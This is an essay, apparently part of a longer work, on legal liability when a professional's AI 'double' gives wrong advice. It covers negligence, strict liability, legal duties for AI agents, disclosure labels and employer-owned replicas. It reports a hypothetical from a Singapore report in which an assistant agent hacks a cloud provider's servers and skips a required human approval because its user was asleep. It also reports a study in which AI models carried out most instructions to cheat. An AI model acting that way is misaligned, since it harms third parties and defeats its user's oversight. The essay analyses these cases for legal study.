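The case against the vendor depends on how the double arrived at the wrong deadline. To find out, an investigator would need the log of the conversation, including the passages the search returned, the model's instructions and the reply. They could then ask the double the same question again with one thing changed. If it answers "180 days" after an old article is removed from the corpus, that article probably caused the error. The test isn't perfect, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the vendor may have switched to a newer model since the worker used the double.

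Suppose the search found an article from 2015 in which the lawyer gave the deadline as one year, and the model repeated it. The software worked as the vendor designed it, and the lawyer supplied the mistake. The European directive would be of little use against the vendor even if it covered financial loss, because it treats the content of an article as information and not as a product. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, proposes treating substandard training data as a manufacturing defect. A court that extended that idea to a double's corpus might treat the lawyer as a manufacturer. The vendor might still share the blame if its platform gave the lawyer no way to find and remove old material.

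The result changes if the lawyer's material was accurate. Perhaps the corpus contained one article about the worker's type of claim, with its 180-day limit, and another about a different claim with a one-year limit. The search returned the wrong article, and the model repeated it. The vendor's search is probably at fault, especially if the vendor knew of similar mix-ups in other doubles. The worker might still find the lawyer easier to sue, because the lawyer offered the service and could have tested such an obvious question. The lawyer could then try to recover the money from the vendor, though the vendor's terms may cap what it owes.

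The search might also have found nothing about deadlines, leaving the model to produce "one year" from its general training. The vendor would then be more to blame than the model developer, because everyone in the business knows that models sometimes invent answers, and the vendor let this one answer in the lawyer's voice on a subject the lawyer's work didn't cover. The vendor could have designed the double to reply that it had no answer. The case for holding the vendor responsible is strongest here, because the same design could mislead the clients of every professional on the platform. If the lawyer had switched off a safeguard so that the double would answer more questions, much of the blame would return to the lawyer.

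The model developer is most exposed to a claim if the search returned the right article, the article plainly said 180 days, and the model still wrote "one year". Even then, a single mistake would prove little. The lawyer or the vendor would have a much better claim if they could show that the model often misread such passages and that the developer knew but hadn't told its customers.

The log may also show that an error had several causes, such as an outdated article and a vendor search that ranked it above a newer one. Under AB 316, California's law against blaming the AI's autonomy, the lawyer, the vendor and the developer could still dispute how much each should pay.

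All of this assumes the log still exists. The worker discovered the mistake in the eighth month, so a vendor that deleted its logs after 90 days would have nothing to show the lawyer or the court. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would require the consumer-facing agents it covers to keep records of their actions.

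## The view that responsibility spreads until no one holds it

A complete log can show which part of an AI double produced a mistake, but it may not show that anyone deserves blame for it. Some philosophers and lawyers expect such cases to become common. They think that as software acts more independently and more companies are involved in it, each person's share of the responsibility will become too small for anyone to answer for the harm.

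### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Matthias began with the common principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it. Control requires knowing how the machine will behave and being able to change that behaviour. A factory owner who runs a press with a missing guard meets both conditions. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either for some of the resulting harm, and that society must give up such machines or accept the gap.

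One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use something they can't predict. The owner of a bad-tempered dog can be responsible for a bite without having decided which visitor it would bite. Similarly, the hypothetical employment lawyer chose to let a double answer strangers' legal questions, even though the lawyer didn't choose the words "one year". Matthias's argument is strongest when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, but anyone who uses a language model today should expect it to get some facts wrong.

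In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Several people also contribute to what a double does. Suppose the vendor knows that its search often confuses similar articles, and the lawyer knows that two similar legal claims have different deadlines. They can prevent the mistake only by combining what they know. This problem is easier to fix than Matthias's gap, because the law can require the vendor to tell the lawyer about the fault.

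An AI agent might divide one person's task among thousands of subagents, leaving no human able to reconstruct easily what happened, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* Weinstock and two colleagues propose sorting AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. In their scheme, New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips, is a "Pomeranian", a fairly harmless system with a clear owner who must put things right. A system that helps to prioritise emergency patients is a "pit bull", which needs closer regulation. The worst gaps in accountability come from "wolves", dangerous systems that nobody controls.

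An AI double has someone's name on it, so it is hard to treat it as ownerless, like a wild animal. A lawyer's double may be one of the more dangerous kinds, since it can lose someone an $80,000 claim, but it still has an owner.

The gap may be wider in criminal law. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts by itself. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil fears an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law would hold nobody liable. Neither of the invented lawyer's problems depends on a crime.

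### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the system and the companies behind it.

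One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had only minutes to work out what was happening. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

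If Matthias is right, a client may suffer a loss that nobody has to answer for, whereas Elish's view implies that somebody will answer for it, though possibly the wrong person. A licensed professional is an obvious person to blame, because clients know who the professional is and a regulator can discipline them, even though the error may have come from a vendor the client doesn't know about.

But the lawyer who owns a double differs from the pilots, because the lawyer chose the automation, set its limits, could switch it off at any time and hoped to profit from it. Elish's idea applies better to a junior employee whose firm tells them to monitor a hundred of a double's conversations a day on top of their other work, or to a professor whose university controls the professor's double.

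Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same accident, since Matthias asks who deserves blame and Elish asks who gets it. Experiments can help mainly with Elish's question.

### Whom mock jurors blame

The best evidence comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. Some read that the radiologist had used AI, and the researchers varied whether the AI had found the problem.

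In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story contained no AI. The figure fell only to 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to 72.9 per cent when the AI had found it. The pattern was similar in the chest case, where 78.7 per cent found the radiologist liable if the AI had caught the cancer and 63.5 per cent if it hadn't, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

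Participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for ignoring an alarm about the bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share from half to a third.

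Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's working method mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the experiment, which had 282 participants. Nearly 75 per cent found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news service, notes that nobody knows whether a second look would help as much if the AI had also missed the problem.

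Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared the United States with Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts. They analyzed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

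Americans rated doctors who gave the unusual dose with the AI's support at 5.16 and those who gave it against the AI's advice at 4.74, so the AI's support made the same treatment seem more reasonable. German doctors also rated the first group higher, but German laypeople saw no clear difference. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and opinions about AI may have changed since. But the American results matched those of an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which recruited 2,000 people in March 2020.

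These results give Elish's worry some support. Software that makes the same mistake as a doctor doesn't reduce the doctor's blame much, at least in the brain-bleed case. But participants judged only the doctor, so the experiments can't show how jurors would divide blame between a doctor and the AI's developer. The doctors also made the final decision, so they are poor examples of people with little control.

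The hypothetical lawyer was asleep when the AI double answered. Jurors might be lenient because the lawyer never saw the question, or harsh because nobody with a licence considered it. The results on second reviews suggest that jurors value signs of human judgment, and a lawyer who left the conversation unread for months could not show any. Nobody has yet run this kind of experiment with a double.

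### How people use the distance

People can also create a responsibility gap on purpose. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report them.

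| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, so the last figure includes some fairly mild dishonesty. Still, people cheated much more when they didn't have to spell out what they wanted. A second study, with 801 people, gave similar results.

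The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll task, people were no more likely to ask an AI model to cheat than to ask a human. But across two tasks, humans who received instructions to cheat fully carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of them, while AI models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their results probably apply less well today than the human results do.

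Although the experiment measured cheating rather than blame, it suggests how the law should treat vague instructions. A lawyer who tells a double to "sign up as many clients as possible" never has to ask it to mislead anyone. If courts excused professionals for everything they hadn't specifically requested, professionals would be safest giving the vaguest instructions.

### Singapore's runaway assistant

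Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community whether existing law could deal with AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their discussions from March to May. The participants included academics, lawyers in private practice and employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but they did not speak for their institutions.

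Most of the group thought courts could handle many cases with contract and negligence law, perhaps with some adaptation. They were less confident about harm that nobody could have foreseen.

A defendant is generally liable in negligence only if they could have foreseen a risk of harm to the claimant and the general type of harm, but they don't need to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A company that uses an AI agent to trade might never imagine the agent stealing from other people's accounts, but it should know that the agent could cause financial losses. The agent's unexpected behaviour therefore doesn't automatically excuse the company.

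Some members went further, arguing that everyone now knows AI agents are unpredictable and so accepts the risk. This argument is too broad unless courts limit it to particular types of harm, because otherwise every loss would be foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement would have no effect.

The group tested these ideas on an invented case. Alice uses Company Y's personal assistant, an agent that can operate a computer. Y warns in its terms that the agent may do unexpected things and says that users remain responsible for them. Alice tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She also gives it access to a document, stored with a cloud company, Z, that contains her card details.

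Alice asks the agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The agent can't open the document because Z is down for maintenance, so it hacks into Z's servers. The hack further disrupts Z and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. According to its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as high-impact and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

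#### The case under negligence

Z and its customers would first have to show that someone owed them a duty of care. Company Y might be too remote from them to owe one, since a duty to everyone its agent could harm would be close to a duty to the whole world.

They would then have to find someone who was careless. The group looked at what each participant could control:

- The *model developer* could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could disclose its weaknesses.
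- The *tool supplier* provided software that clicked where the agent told it to. It worked properly, so the supplier is hard to blame unless it should have blocked the actions used in the hack.
- *Company Y* could test the whole agent and build in a step for human approval.
- *Alice* could give clear instructions, and she did. The group doubted that an ordinary user should have to watch a general-purpose assistant constantly.

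Causation is also hard to establish. The agent's written reasoning suggests that a stricter instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but such reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why a model acted. A court might also decide that no one could have foreseen that booking a class would lead to something as extreme as hacking a server. The group accepted that the hack might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

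#### The case under strict liability

Under strict liability, Z and its customers wouldn't need to prove carelessness. The law could name a group of companies, such as the model developer and Company Y, and let victims claim from any of them. The companies could then share the cost, or one could pay first and recover contributions from the others.

Some members liked strict liability because victims wouldn't have to figure out how the technology worked. Others feared that businesses would avoid useful products if they faced unlimited claims for unpredictable harm. They also objected that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies alike and give users less reason to behave responsibly.

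A company that tests its agent well should have fewer accidents, so it should pay less even if each victim has the same right to compensation. This weakens the objection about careful companies. Unlimited claims are a more serious concern. The group suggested several possible limits, including capping damages and applying strict liability only to high-risk uses. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill from US Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

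The group didn't decide who should bear an unforeseeable loss. At present, the loss "falls where it lands", as the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises it. In Alice's case, it would land on Z and the people whose identities were stolen.

### Giving the software duties of its own

Some scholars would fill the gap in responsibility by making the software answerable to the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when users ask them to. They worry most about high-stakes work, especially in government, where an obedient AI agent might carry out orders that a human official would refuse.

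Software can't break a law that doesn't apply to it, so one proposal is to make AI agents *legal actors*. The law would recognise an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without making it a legal person or giving it any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights but few duties.

One objection is that an AI agent is only a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could detect an attempted murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. They think an agent that can reason about the law and change its behaviour is more like that knife than an ordinary one.

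Giving AI agents legal duties would affect a professional's double mainly through vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for software, because software commits no wrong of its own. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that a legal duty would remove this obstacle. If the double owed the worker reasonable care and breached that duty by guessing the deadline, a court could hold the lawyer liable, much as it would for a careless receptionist.

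A simpler alternative is to ask whether the act would have been wrongful if a human had done it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, took this approach, making developers of certain models strictly liable for conduct that would be negligent in an adult human. O'Keefe prefers real duties because future AI agents may act in ways no human could, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or copying themselves. But a double that tells a worker the wrong deadline is easy to compare with a human adviser, so the simpler test would probably be enough for that case.

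Either approach still needs a rule about who stands in the employer's place. The lawyer gave the double its job, but the vendor and the model developer also shaped its behaviour. Unless the law assigns liability to one of them or makes them share it, the problem of many hands remains.

Designing software to obey the law is also harder than imposing a duty on it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that trained models aren't conventional code and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for humans may not deal well with actions that are harmless from one person but damaging at an AI system's speed or scale. A willingness to obey the law wouldn't have saved the worker's claim either, because the double was wrong about the law.

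#### Whether the software would shield its owner

Critics fear that blaming the software would distract attention from the people who built and used it. A vendor could apologise for what "the agent" had done, as if the agent were a bad employee rather than a faulty product the vendor had sold.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they want to add duties for AI agents without removing any from humans. Developers and users would be responsible for ensuring that their agents followed the law. They argue that if agents had no duties, people could hand work to a new kind of actor with fewer duties than a human doing the same job. Their reply works for the invented lawyer only if the new law clearly requires a person or company to pay when the double breaches its duty, because the double has no money of its own to pay a worker who is owed $80,000.

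### A double with its own money

The law could treat the double as a separate legal person, rather like a company, and require it to hold assets or insurance. The worker could then sue the double without proving that the lawyer, the vendor or the developer had been careless. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status, "electronic persons", for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not take up the idea.

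Personhood for the double would benefit the owner most if the double's liability replaced the owner's. Suppose the lawyer put $20,000 into the double. That sum would protect the lawyer from future claims. The worker would recover a quarter of the $80,000, and the lawyer could build another double the next day.

Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring full insurance and letting victims pursue the owner for anything left unpaid. But requiring the lawyer to insure the double would protect the worker just as well without creating a new legal person.

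In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has given legal personality to things that aren't human for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols, rivers and the Islamic endowments known as waqfs. These have all acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent reverses this arrangement, because it acts without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human behind it. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone to account.

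Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, also thinks AI agents can become subjects of law in practice without being legal persons, because their conduct will comply with the law or break it whatever their status. Kolt expects them eventually to make contracts and perhaps bring lawsuits as they pursue their goals. A double that answers a lawyer's enquiries does not need these powers. If it did become a legal person, it would still need a human to manage its money and respond to claims, and the lawyer would be the obvious candidate.

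### When everyone took reasonable care

In a further version of the case, the lawyer again tested and monitored the double carefully, and the vendor and the developer were careful too. The vendor designed the double to decline questions that the corpus didn't cover. The developer tested the model thoroughly and disclosed its known weaknesses. The search found the right article, which gave the deadline as 180 days, but the model still told the worker "one year".

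The worker's lawyers would look for a precaution somebody missed. Perhaps the vendor should have sent the lawyer an alert whenever the double mentioned a deadline. Cases in which nobody could reasonably have done more are probably rarer than the idea of a responsibility gap suggests, particularly once a type of mistake is well known.

Some will remain, though, and under ordinary negligence law the worker may then bear the whole $80,000 loss. The worker's case would fail because nobody had been careless. Foreseeability was the obstacle when Alice's agent hacked a server, but here everyone could foresee that a wrong deadline might make someone lose a legal claim.

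Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in this case, but that doesn't mean the worker should bear the loss. IMDA suggests considering who benefits from an agent, how well its makers disclosed its limits and whether the victim relied on it reasonably. The lawyer and the vendor hoped to earn money from the agent, and the worker had good reason to trust an answer given in an employment lawyer's name. Even with a general warning that AI can make mistakes, the worker wouldn't have known that this deadline was wrong.

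The lawyer can also spread the cost. If the double answers 2,000 enquiries a year and makes one $80,000 mistake every ten years, compensating the victims costs an average of $4 per enquiry. The lawyer can include that in the price of the service or insure against it, but the worker has only one claim and can't spread its loss in this way.

The law could therefore make the lawyer compensate the worker without treating the lawyer as a wrongdoer. The lawyer could recover a share from the vendor or the developer if the law or the contracts between them allowed it, and a regulator could decide there was nothing to punish. This would reduce the danger of a moral crumple zone, as long as the lawyer didn't end up paying for everyone else's mistakes.

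The half-price letter doesn't raise the same problem, because a contract can bind someone who was perfectly careful.

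## Whether it matters that the agent is modelled on the professional

Suppose the employment lawyer had put an ordinary chatbot on the practice's website instead of an AI double. The chatbot uses the same platform and searches the same articles, but it is called "Assistant" and writes in a neutral tone. The worker gets the answer "one year" and loses the same $80,000.

The professional responsibility view treats an agent the same whether or not it is modelled on the lawyer, because the lawyer's licence covers whatever the practice offers the public. Air Canada also had to compensate Jake Moffatt for what its chatbot told him, though the chatbot wasn't modelled on anyone. People who think the likeness matters reply that the worker might have checked the Assistant's answer elsewhere, but had less reason to check an answer that seemed to come from an employment lawyer.

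### Trusting a person through a machine

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), who are designing AI agents that represent office workers to their colleagues, argue in *From Role to Person* that someone who consults such an agent is really trusting the colleague it represents. If an answer looks wrong, the user can't tell whether the agent represents the colleague poorly, the colleague really holds that view, or the model has made a mistake. The argument comes from design discussions, not an experiment, but it fits the worker, who had never met the lawyer and had nothing to compare the answer with.

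The lawyer will say in their own defence that a label told the worker they were talking to an AI. Some evidence suggests that people discount advice they believe a machine wrote. Choudhury (2024), in *Wade Test*, asked a firm's employees to tell their chief executive's answers from those of an AI trained on the executive's past communications. The employees were right 59 per cent of the time, and they rated answers as less helpful when they believed an AI had written them, whoever the real author was.

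However, a client can think less of an answer and still act on it. For *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) asked 650 American adults to imagine they were having dental implant surgery. Each watched an aftercare video presented by a real person or an AI avatar. Telling viewers that AI had made the video had no clear effect on whether they intended to follow the instructions. But viewers who were told this were about 0.3 points less willing, on a seven-point scale, to return to the same dentist than people who had watched the real person. The data are from December 2023, and the avatar didn't imitate the patient's own dentist.

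If clients of a double behave the same way, a label may cost the professional some business without making anyone more careful.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a more recent experiment, suggests why. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Their opinions shifted by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the label also said that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and how, the shift fell to 6.3 points. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the plain label gave them almost no new information.

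Political persuasion isn't legal advice, and the invented double had no hidden aim. But the worker, too, probably knew they were typing to software. They didn't know that no lawyer would read the answer for months, or that it might come from a 2015 article. Putting those facts in a label next to the answer would give them a much better reason to check the deadline. Nobody appears to have tested such a label on a professional's double.

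Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Because the law requires it, such a notice may be weak evidence that a client was foolish to trust the answer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that disclosure can deepen trust, much as an audience can enjoy a magic show while knowing that the magic isn't real. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study of 52 people, found that some took a warning about errors as a sign of the AI's honesty.

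A court isn't bound by how people usually behave, and could decide that a reasonable person would have heeded the label. Jurors may also blame the client. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 American adults divided fault for accidents involving AI, and 36 per cent put some of it on the AI itself. When the researchers explained that an AI can't legally be at fault, participants moved that blame to the victim or the person using the AI in between 27 and 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

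The worker is both the victim and the person who typed the question, so jurors could blame them in both roles. The worker has a good reply, which is that they put a question about employment law to an agent modelled on an employment lawyer. None of the experiment's scenarios involved such an agent, so it can't show how far jurors would accept this reply.

### Whose standard the answer has to meet

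If the double presents its answer as the lawyer's own, it might seem natural to judge that answer by what the lawyer would have said. Rory Lynch, a lawyer who specialises in protecting reputations, similarly advises business owners in *Thinking of creating a digital clone* to make sure a clone's answers match what they would say to a client directly.

Making an agent faithful to the professional is sensible business advice, but fidelity is a poor legal test. If the lawyer wrongly believes that the deadline is one year, a faithful double will repeat the mistake, and the worker will still lose the claim. The ordinary professional standard avoids this problem because it is based on what a competent employment lawyer would have said.

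The likeness can still raise the standard. American negligence law generally requires a professional to have the normal skill of the profession, unless they claim to have more or less. A lawyer who advertises "twenty years of whistleblowing cases, available all night" has claimed more. Suppose a visitor describes a dismissal that gives rise to an obscure whistleblowing claim with a very short deadline. Most employment lawyers would miss it, but specialists would not. If the double misses it, the visitor could win a negligence case that would have failed without the advertisement. A neutral office chatbot with the same advertisement should have to meet the same standard, so the claim of expertise matters more here than the face or voice.

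It is less clear whether a client can expect the skill of one exceptional individual. In 1972, an English judge hearing the Duchess of Argyll's case against her solicitor wondered whether a client who hires an unusually experienced lawyer is entitled to more than ordinary competence, but left the question open. The argument for a higher standard is that the client chose that person and perhaps paid extra. That argument is weaker when the client has chosen a $30 subscription to the agent over paying the person's usual fee.

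A personal standard would also be hard to apply. The professional would have to testify about what they would have said, knowing which answer would help their case. The double's answer would be poor evidence of what the professional would have said. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built AI versions of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. On a separate measure of accuracy, the AI versions scored 0.748, while the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person.

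Those people were survey participants, and the questions covered topics like politics, privacy and luxury shopping. A double that can search millions of words of a consultant's research should do better on the consultant's own subject. But the experiment shows that an AI can have plenty of information about someone and still give mostly generic answers.

Whether the agent is modelled on the professional may matter more for coaches and consultants than for lawyers. Executive coaching has few agreed methods, so it is hard to say what a competent coach would have advised. But a coach who sells "my advice, whenever you need it" has promised their own advice. If the agent mostly gives the underlying model's generic advice, the client may have a claim that the product wasn't as described, even if the advice was decent. They might recover only the subscription fee, though, not their losses from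 following the advice.

### Selling access and adopting the answers

Some owners not only put their name on a double but also praise it or send people to it. Lenny Rachitsky told The Straits Times that when people ask him for advice, he sometimes replies that "you should actually ask Lennybot about this". Lynch quotes Rob Dix, a property expert with a double, who told the BBC that people "get good responses to whatever they ask" as long as the AI learns from his team's words. A client could reasonably take either remark as a recommendation from someone who knows the product.

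It is difficult to argue that a professional who recommends a double and charges for it has adopted its answers in advance, because nobody can approve a sentence they have never seen. Ratification would fail for the same reason. The owner of a double sells answers that don't yet exist, whereas an author has at least read their own book before it goes on sale.

It makes more sense to say the owner vouches for the service. An owner who calls the double reliable without having tested it may be careless in saying so, and a client who relied on that statement could sue over it rather than over the software's output. Charging money strengthens the client's claim because it creates a contract, and courts often read a promise of reasonable care into contracts for services. But an owner who tested the double well and described its limits honestly has not guaranteed every reply.

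The owner can adopt a particular answer later. If the lawyer reads the worker's conversation and writes, "As my double explained, you have plenty of time", the mistake is now the lawyer's own.

Grammarly, a company that makes writing software, offered AI-written feedback under the names of real journalists, novelists and academics without their agreement. Casey Newton, one of the journalists named in this "expert review" feature, found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page stating that the experts had not endorsed the product, according to Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. The journalist Julia Angwin sued in March 2026, arguing that this fine print did little to correct the impression of real expert guidance, according to ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent*. Times Higher Education's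 *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that Grammarly has withdrawn the tool.

A Grammarly user who saw Angwin's name may have trusted the feedback as much as a client trusts a professional's AI double. Yet it would be absurd to make Angwin pay if the feedback ruined somebody's job application. The client's trust alone therefore can't make the named person responsible. That person must also have agreed to the use of their name, or at least have had some power to stop it.

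### Old advice and new models

A professional doesn't normally have to update everything they have published. Someone who finds the lawyer's 2015 article in a library can see the date and wonder whether the law has changed. The double removes that clue by answering today's question in the present tense. By keeping the double open, the lawyer is offering the advice now and can hardly claim to have given it in 2015, so the lawyer should remove outdated articles from it.

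An owner with two million words of material can't reread it all every month, so it makes sense to leave old work out of the corpus or keep the double away from subjects that change quickly. But the size of the corpus is a weak argument for letting clients bear the risk, because they can't see what is in it.

Andersson and Elmqvist suggest showing users whether the agent is passing on something the professional wrote or inferring what the professional might think. If the answer had been labelled "from an article of March 2015", the worker could have seen how old the source was, as a reader in a library can.

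A double can change even if its owner does nothing. Methuku and Myakala (2025) warn in *Digital Doppelgangers* that companies offering AI clones may keep partial control over how the clones respond, and that a clone may grow less like the person over time. Suppose the lawyer tests the double thoroughly in January, and it declines every question its corpus doesn't cover. In March the vendor switches to a new model that is more willing to guess. The voice and face stay the same, so neither the lawyer nor the client has any reason to notice the change.

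If the vendor made the change without telling anyone, it should bear most of the loss as between itself and the lawyer, because only the vendor knew that the January tests no longer meant much. If it gave a month's notice and a way to try the new model, a lawyer who didn't try it would be the careless one. The client might sue the lawyer in either case. A lawyer who had no warning could reply that they took reasonable care, but that reply would get weaker with each month they went without retesting.

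### When the employer owns the double

So far the professional has owned the double, but an employer can run one without much involvement from the person it imitates. At Wasabi, a cloud storage company, the manager of digital content made an AI video of the head of sales, Jon Howes, for an internal meeting. According to The Straits Times, the video showed the rather staid Howes on a horse in a cowboy costume. The video was a joke, but the same arrangement would work for a double that advises customers.

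Employers already have most of the material they need to build a replica of an employee. The maker of one such product told Verdict that it trains replicas on employees' emails, WhatsApp and Slack messages, and reports. The replica can then answer emails while the employee is off work. Mondaq's *AI digital twins in the workplace* explains that in Britain, employers generally own the intellectual property staff create as part of their jobs, unless the contract says otherwise. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that a replica may also capture someone's judgement and professional identity, and asks whether a former employee could object to its continued use. According to Bloor Research's *Digital twinning*, contracts don't yet deal with this.

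The question of who owns an agent modelled on a professional becomes pressing when that person leaves. The human-resources analyst Josh Bersin, whose company uses AI versions of its staff, has asked who would own the one that a senior colleague left behind. In its plan for doubles of departing employees, Sensay assumes that the employer will keep the doubles.

Suppose the invented lawyer had worked for a large firm, which built the double and kept it on its website after the lawyer left for a competitor in June. In October the double gives the worker the wrong deadline. The worker believes, as reasonably as before, that the lawyer stands behind the answer. But the lawyer can't read the conversations, correct the corpus or switch the double off.

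The firm should answer for this mistake because it controls the double, earns the fees, and has let clients think the lawyer still works there. Conduct rules forbid lawyers from making misleading statements about their services, so the likeness makes the firm's position worse. The firm has also lost the person best placed to notice that the old material is out of date.

The former employee can also be at fault, for example if they gave the double the wrong deadline before leaving, or knew about the error and said nothing. Royalties could matter too. Bloor Research expects that workers may start demanding them for AI twins that keep using their skills. A lawyer who collected a royalty on every conversation would find it harder to deny a connection to the double, although the payment alone wouldn't give them any control over it.

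#### The bill on digital twins

The British MP Chi Onwurah proposed a law on digital twins in September 2026. The *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) describes digital twins as software that uses personal data to model someone's preferences or behaviour. Onwurah (2026) said in a press release that the bill would stop technology companies from "stealth-twinning" people, for example by building models of them from their purchases and social media activity to target advertising.

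Chi Onwurah MP's *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* proposes a wide definition, covering any digital replica that simulates a person's appearance or thinking and has characteristics such as their speech, knowledge or personality. This would include an AI double of a lawyer. Making one would require the person's explicit consent, with exemptions for purposes such as educational research and for people who have died. The consent would have to be freely given, but an employee who fears losing their job may be unable to refuse.

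The proposal doesn't cover who answers when a twin made with consent gives bad advice, or what happens to an employer's twin of an employee who leaves. British data protection law generally lets people withdraw consent, so a former employee might be able to have the twin taken down, but this wouldn't help a client who had already relied on its advice. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass without government support.

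Onwurah's proposal also mentions Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which treats a person's name, voice and likeness as property that they can sell or license. An employee there might sign those rights over in an employment contract. The firm could then own the name as well as the corpus, while clients still trusted the person.

### What a court would have to find

In many cases the likeness would only strengthen a claim the client already had. It would decide a case only if a court found that the client would not have acted on the same words from an ordinary office chatbot. A worker could show this if they had looked for the lawyer by name after a friend's recommendation and ignored what two other chatbots told them that evening. This would be harder to show for a worker who found the website by searching for "free legal advice".

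The court would also have to find that the client's trust was reasonable despite any label, and that the professional was responsible for creating that trust. Professionals would normally be responsible if they lent their name to the double, or left their name on it when they could remove it. Angwin did neither, and the lawyer whose old firm kept the double could not remove the name.

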